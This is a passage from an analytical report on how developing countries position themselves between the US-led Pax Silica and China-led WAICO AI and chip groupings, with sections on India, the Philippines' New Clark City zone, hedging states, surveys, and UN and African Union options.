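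SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members have nearly half the world's population. Based on national population figures, the share appears to be about 40%, or 3.3 billion people, of whom 1.4 billion live in China. WAICO's other members have about 1.9 billion people, compared with about 1.7 billion in Pax Silica's ten developing members. Almost all of those 1.7 billion live in India, so the American group's standing among developing states, measured by population, depends heavily on India.

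### India: left out, then invited

India was the most notable absence when seven governments signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025. It has a large software industry and a growing chip sector, and Indian opposition politicians asked why the United States had left it out. The most likely reason is a trade dispute. In August 2025 the Trump administration had raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50%, half of which was a penalty for buying Russian oil. In January 2026 the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said the United States would invite India to join. The two governments announced an interim trade deal in early February that cut the tariff to 18%, and India signed the declaration on 20 February at its own AI summit.

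In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) argues that Pax Silica was always mainly about AI, although many Indian newspapers had described it as a semiconductor club, and that this is why India signed at an AI summit. He counts seven uses of "artificial intelligence" in the declaration and one of "semiconductors".

India wanted chips above all. Bhandari identifies computing power as the main bottleneck for Indian developers, who rely on processors from Nvidia and Google. Indian officials wanted to be sure that nothing like the AI Diffusion Rule's cap on India's chip imports would return. Indian companies are also among the top ten suppliers of the backup power systems and switchgear that large data centres use.

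India has received no obvious benefit from signing. Indian companies can import advanced chips without a licence, but they could do that before India signed. Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced Indian investments of $15 billion, $17.5 billion and $35 billion between October and December 2025, before India joined the group. The clearest gain is that India can help shape the five working groups, because it was, according to Combs, one of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November.

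Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) reports that Helberg condemned economic blackmail and "weaponized dependency" at the signing in New Delhi. He presumably had China in mind, but until a few weeks earlier the United States had charged a 50% tariff on Indian goods, partly to punish India for a foreign-policy choice. Bhandari wants Washington to assure India that it will not arbitrarily withdraw technology that India adopts. Neither Pax Silica declaration contains such an assurance, so India protects itself by keeping alternatives.

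Since June 2021, Indian telecoms companies have had to buy new equipment from sources that the government's cyber-security coordinator trusts. This kept Huawei out of India's 5G networks without a public ban or a promise to any other government. Bhandari expects India to handle Chinese AI suppliers the same way if it decides to exclude them. India would then do roughly what the United States wants, but could change its mind without breaking an agreement.

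The Indian government also rents out more than 38,000 AI processors at subsidised prices and supports Indian companies that build their own models. Most of those processors are American, so the policy reduces India's dependence on American models more than its dependence on American chips. Indian companies might prefer cheap Chinese hardware, but for now they mostly cannot get it because Chinese chipmakers are struggling to meet demand at home. India has therefore not yet had to choose between cheap Chinese hardware and its standing with the US government.

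India has not joined WAICO, although it belongs to BRICS alongside China. It promotes its own, much looser New Delhi AI Declaration instead. Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi AI Declaration grows to 91 signatories with 3 new nations* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed the declaration after the February summit, bringing the total to 91 countries and international organisations. The United States and China both endorsed it. Governments risked little by endorsing it, because its commitments are voluntary and India has no chips to give or withhold.

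### The Philippines and New Clark City

The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and agreed to host its first large project, an industrial zone for chip manufacturing, electronics and AI. The site is in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, on land that was once part of an American military reservation. The Philippine Senate voted in 1991 against keeping the American bases, and many Filipinos still judge projects with the United States in light of that history.

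The zone covers 4,000 acres, or 16.2 square kilometres, the figure given in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*. Published figures differ by a factor of ten. A zone ten times larger could not fit into New Clark City, which covers about 94.5 square kilometres. A zone ten times smaller would cover only about 300 American football fields, but Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, compares the zone to 3,000.

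| | Figure for the zone | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 16.2 square kilometres | About 17% of New Clark City |
| Investment | About $70 billion over ten years | Net foreign direct investment in the whole country was $8.9 billion in 2024 |
| Direct jobs | About 200,000 | TSMC expected about 6,000 from its first three Arizona factories, which cost $65 billion |
| Water | Up to 90 million litres a day | Household use of 600,000 people at 150 litres each |

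The figures of $70 billion in investment and 200,000 jobs come from a Senate hearing on 14 August 2026, and they are hard to reconcile if the zone is to make advanced chips. At TSMC's ratio of jobs to investment, $70 billion would create about 6,500 jobs. Assembling and testing chips employs many more people for the same investment, and the Philippines already does a lot of it. If 200,000 jobs do appear, most will probably be in assembly and testing. They could still be good jobs, but a zone full of assembly plants would deliver less of the technology transfer in advanced chipmaking that was also promised at the hearing.

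The government's estimate of 90 million litres of water a day equals a layer of 5.6 millimetres over the whole zone, close to what a growing rice field loses to evaporation. Factories need water every day, including in dry months when nearby towns are short of it, whereas farms need most of theirs in the growing season. Power needs depend on how much of the zone becomes data centres. Demand on the grid of Luzon, the main island, peaked at about 14 gigawatts in 2024, and one data centre the size of Stargate UAE would add 7% to that.

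#### Whose law applies?

In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, who heads the state agency that manages the site, said that the United States had asked for American law to apply in the zone and for diplomatic immunity for its staff. He said that the Philippine government had refused and that Philippine law would apply. A week later Helberg denied seeking immunity. He said that his earlier remarks had been taken out of context and that he wanted legal certainty for investors. The State Department did not explain why the two accounts differed.

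The American aim is reasonable up to a point, since a company that plans to spend billions wants to know which courts will settle a dispute. But commercial contracts usually meet that need with international arbitration, which doesn't require immunity. Foreign companies cannot own land in the Philippines, but a 2025 law lets them lease it for up to 99 years. The length and price of the leases may matter more to Filipinos than the dispute over immunity, because a lease signed now could last for several generations.

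#### The opponents and the government's reply

More than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica, according to Maxwell, and tens of thousands of people joined its protests in November. Farmers' groups fear the loss of farmland, and one calls the zone a "massive sellout". Scientists and environmental groups expect mining companies to dig up more Philippine nickel, copper and cobalt for factories abroad. Left-wing members of Congress object to any special legal status for foreigners.

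The Ayta, an Indigenous people who live and farm in the hills around New Clark City, have the most to lose. Activists say the project could displace hundreds of them. A similar dispute broke out in 2019, when Ayta families accused the same state agency of ordering them off their farms during construction of a sports complex. The agency replied that the land belonged to the government, and offered them money. Under a 1997 law, developers need the free and informed consent of Indigenous peoples to build on their ancestral land. The Ayta can use this law only if officials recognise the land as ancestral, and many Ayta claims there lack a formal title.

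Police used force against some of the marchers at the November protests around the ASEAN summit in the Philippines. KAPATID, a group that supports political prisoners, said its count of them rose from 551 to 857 in one day, which would mean 306 arrests. The figure comes from an opponent and uses the group's own definition of a political prisoner.

The government answers that the zone will stay under Philippine law and bring investment the country badly needs. Ceferino Rodolfo, an under-secretary at the trade department, has said that foreign companies will have to offset the environmental and social costs themselves, without extra subsidies. This is the right principle, but it leaves out who will measure those costs and what happens to a company that doesn't pay. The government would answer its critics better by publishing clear rules on both before the first lease than by producing another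 estimate of jobs.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs expects the zone to give the United States and its allies a stronger reason to protect shipping around the Philippines, which has a territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea. It advises Manila to use this to seek firmer defence commitments. Opponents of the zone fear that factories important to the American supply chain would become targets in a war. Both effects are possible, but the United States has had a mutual defence treaty with the Philippines since 1951, so the zone would add less protection than it would for a country without one.

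Hosting the largest project has not given the Philippines much formal influence in Pax Silica. It was not among the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration. One of the declaration's working groups will deal with secure industrial hubs.

### How governments explain their choices

Kazakhstan is the clearest case of hedging, which means keeping ties with rival lead states so as not to depend on either. It lies between Russia and China and calls its foreign policy "multi-vector". Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after the country joined Pax Silica. Washington would still want Kazakhstan in Pax Silica for its minerals. The country mines about 40% of the world's uranium and agreed in November 2025 to develop a tungsten deposit with an American company.

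**Indonesia** also sees no contradiction between the two groups, although it has joined only WAICO. Its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, told reporters that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica because the two had different priorities, according to Starr. A deputy minister, Angga Raka Prabowo, called WAICO part of "equitable technology transfer", so Indonesia evidently expects practical benefits from it. Indonesia has also kept open the option of working with the United States. In a July 2025 framework for a trade deal, it agreed to lift restrictions on exporting critical minerals to the United States and to cooperate on export controls.

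**Malaysia** presents its neutrality as a commercial advantage. When Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched a national chip strategy in May 2024, he offered his country as "the most neutral and non-aligned location for semiconductor production". The approach has worked well so far. The IMF ranks Malaysia fourth in net exports of AI-related hardware, behind Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand, and American, European and Chinese chip companies all have plants there. Malaysia joined WAICO nine months after signing a trade agreement in which it promised to align with American export controls.

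The founders of Pax Silica left Malaysia out. A consultant interviewed in Ang (2025), *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, pointed to weak infrastructure and scattered talent in much of the region. Ruben Durante, an economist in the same article, expected new members to combine industrial importance with a willingness to align on economic security. Later admissions fit Durante's explanation better. Pax Silica has since admitted Panama and El Salvador, which make far fewer chips than Malaysia, so industrial weakness cannot be what keeps Malaysia out.

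**Brazil** puts more weight on fairness. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told BRICS leaders in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. His government joined WAICO a year later. But Brazil has the world's second-largest reserves of rare earths, and in September 2026 it passed rules that it hopes will help it challenge China's position in that market. Brazil therefore chooses partners by issue, seeking China's support against American dominance in AI and Western customers for minerals that would reduce China's dominance in rare earths.

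**Ethiopia** has said less about what it wants. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry attributes the decision to join to a "growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation. The ministry names no project, sum of money or obligation. For a government with little computing power of its own, joining was an easy way to get priority access to China's training places and cooperation centres if they turn out to be useful.

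**Kenya** hedges more visibly. It is the only WAICO founder that also belongs to the international network for testing advanced AI, and taking part in the network's joint tests gives it some practice in judging models from either side.

Members of WAICO can also have their own aims. Starr quotes a Russian deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, who hopes to use the organisation to promote Russian AI abroad.

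None of these governments has publicly refused to join Pax Silica, and there is no sign that the United States has formally invited Brazil or Ethiopia. Open refusals concern particular terms, such as the Philippines' rejection of American law. The silence of the roughly 110 states in neither group is not evidence of a position, because some are waiting, some have not been invited, and many small governments have more urgent work.

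### Will they have to choose?

The Trump administration may not let states keep joining both Pax Silica and WAICO. In August 2026 Reuters reported that American officials were preparing to tell more than a dozen countries that they would be excluded from Pax Silica if they joined WAICO, according to Yam News' *Singapore Considers Joining China-Led AI Organisation* (2026, in Chinese). The demand has not visibly taken effect, and Kazakhstan still appears on both lists. The threat is also limited because signing Pax Silica gives most countries little additional access to chips. The United States would have to threaten to withhold something more valuable, such as chip licences or market access, and that would affect countries that have never considered joining Pax Silica.

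Singapore has explained its approach in more detail than most. Its Ministry of Digital Development and Information told parliament on 9 September that ASEAN has no position on either group (MDDI, 2026). The ministry decides on each invitation based on its aims, shared interests and fit with existing work. It considers the overall relationship with each partner more useful than one-to-one comparisons between initiatives. Analysts quoted by Yam News warned that joining WAICO could lead to American technology sanctions.

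WAICO's founding agreement allows its council to admit states as observers. They could attend meetings and learn about the projects without signing the agreement. That may suit governments that fear Washington's reaction, though China would gain less from an observer than from a member.

### What surveys and votes show

The best-known survey on choosing sides covers Southeast Asia. For *The State of Southeast Asia: 2024 Survey Report*, the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveyed 1,994 people in research, business, government, civil society and the media in the ten countries then in ASEAN. If ASEAN had to align with one power, 50.5% would have chosen China and 49.5% the United States. A year later, 52.3% chose the United States.

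The regional average hides large differences between countries. In 2024, 75.1% of Malaysian and 73.2% of Indonesian respondents chose China, while 83.3% of Filipino and 79.0% of Vietnamese respondents chose the United States. Three of these four countries later joined the group that matches their respondents' choice. The exception was Vietnam, which joined WAICO. This suggests its government either does not see membership as taking China's side or cares more about what China offers.

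Asked what ASEAN should do about the rivalry, only 8% of respondents said it should choose a side. Almost half wanted ASEAN to become more united so that it could resist pressure from both powers. The respondents were well-informed professionals, not a sample of the public. They were asked about general alignment, and the survey took place two years before either group existed in its present form. It is therefore decent evidence that the region's elites dislike choosing sides, but weak evidence of their views on AI.

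The UN General Assembly adopted a US resolution on trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on building AI capacity that July, both without a vote, and many countries sponsored both. In February 2026, it voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a UN scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. None of the eight other governments that had signed the Pax Silica declaration with the United States by then voted with it.

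Older studies find that material benefits do affect UN votes. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2008) analysed 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that they voted with the United States more often when it gave them direct budget support or grants they could spend freely. *The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2013) examined African and Latin American votes on human rights from 1992 to 2006 and found that countries trading more with China were more likely to vote with it. Neither study concerns technology, but if the pattern holds for AI, training courses and subsidised projects should win less loyalty than money or trade, because the recipient cannot use them as it likes.

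### Useful bargaining or new dependence?

Supporters of hedging say a state that can buy from both China and the United States can seek a better price from each. Miguel Alberto Gomez, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Yam News, argues that WAICO could give Singapore technology it cannot develop alone and make it less dependent on the United States and its partners. Chong Ja Ian, another academic in Singapore, thinks WAICO could increase the country's influence on AI standards if the organisation proves substantial and independent.

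Critics see an old pattern in which poorer countries supply minerals, land, water and power while richer ones keep the design work and the profits. A Philippine coalition of scientists and technologists makes this argument about New Clark City. It goes back at least to the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who argued in 1950 that countries exporting raw materials fall behind because raw material prices tend to decline relative to the prices of manufactured goods. A study by Harvey and colleagues (2010) partly supports him. It followed 25 commodities over as much as four centuries and found a significant downward trend for 11 of them and a lasting upward trend for none. That history is a reason not to base a development plan on high mineral prices, though it may be a poor guide to metals that governments now stockpile for security.

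Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 to make companies process it in the country. By the government's figures, annual nickel exports grew from about $3 billion before the ban to more than $30 billion. But C4ADS, a research organisation in Washington, estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies controlled about 75% of Indonesia's refining capacity. Many of the smelters also run on new coal plants. Defenders of bargaining would predict Indonesia's move up the supply chain, but critics would also predict its greater dependence on Chinese companies.

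The two sides disagree partly because they are considering different stages of an investment. The political economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971 how power shifts after a foreign company builds a mine. The government has to offer good terms before construction, but it can demand more afterwards because the company cannot move the mine. Much the same would apply to a factory in New Clark City, and the Philippines would have more influence over its owner in 2035 than it has now.

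For AI itself, bargaining power shifts in the opposite direction, towards the supplier over time. A ministry can choose among several suppliers before it signs. Once its staff, data and software depend on one system, switching becomes expensive, and its data centres need new chips every few years. Open-weight models reduce the dependence on software but not on hardware. A government that wants to avoid dependence should bargain hardest over software and chips before it signs, and insist on formats that let it move its data to another supplier.

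Bargaining also works best for countries with something scarce to offer. India has a huge market, Indonesia has nickel and Kazakhstan has uranium. Lesotho and Dominica have little that either lead state urgently needs except a vote at the United Nations. Membership of both groups may bring such states some training and equipment but is unlikely to give them much influence over the terms.

### What the United Nations and the African Union can offer

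States with little bargaining power have the most to gain from organisations that give every member a say. The UN's scientific panel on AI gives small states information, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets them speak, but the panel cannot issue orders. Singapore works through the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 UN members that shares experience of digital policy. Singapore's ministry mentions a new commission at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which has members from both the United States and China.

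The UN has much less money to offer. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund of $3 billion to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. That would be twelve times the size of the Pax Silica Fund, but it is a target that depends on voluntary contributions. Shared equally, it would give each developing state about $19 million. At $50 million per megawatt, the whole fund would pay for one 60-megawatt data centre. The money would achieve more if spent on training, local-language data and rented computing time.

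The African Union (AU) adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, asking members to develop their own skills, data, infrastructure and rules. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion from public, private and charitable sources. That sum far exceeds the AU's own resources, since foreign donors pay for most of its programmes. Private companies have moved faster. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in 2025 that it would install 12,000 Nvidia processors in five African countries over several years. That would be a big increase for the continent, though Qatar's deal with Washington allows for 25 times as many.

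The AU's most realistic contribution may be joint purchasing. Thirteen of its 55 members have joined WAICO separately, and each will negotiate alone with China unless they agree to act together. A joint buyer could ask American and Chinese suppliers for the same guarantees on price, data and continued service, and suppliers would have more reason to accept them if they wanted a whole continent's business.

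Joint purchasing has a precedent in the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2021 an African Union purchasing trust ordered 220 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for its members, with a $2 billion guarantee from the African Export-Import Bank. Few African governments could have obtained such a contract alone. But regular deliveries did not begin until August, long after rich countries had received most of their doses. Joint purchasing improved the terms, but it could not secure early delivery for African buyers while vaccines were scarce, and the newest AI chips are also in short supply.
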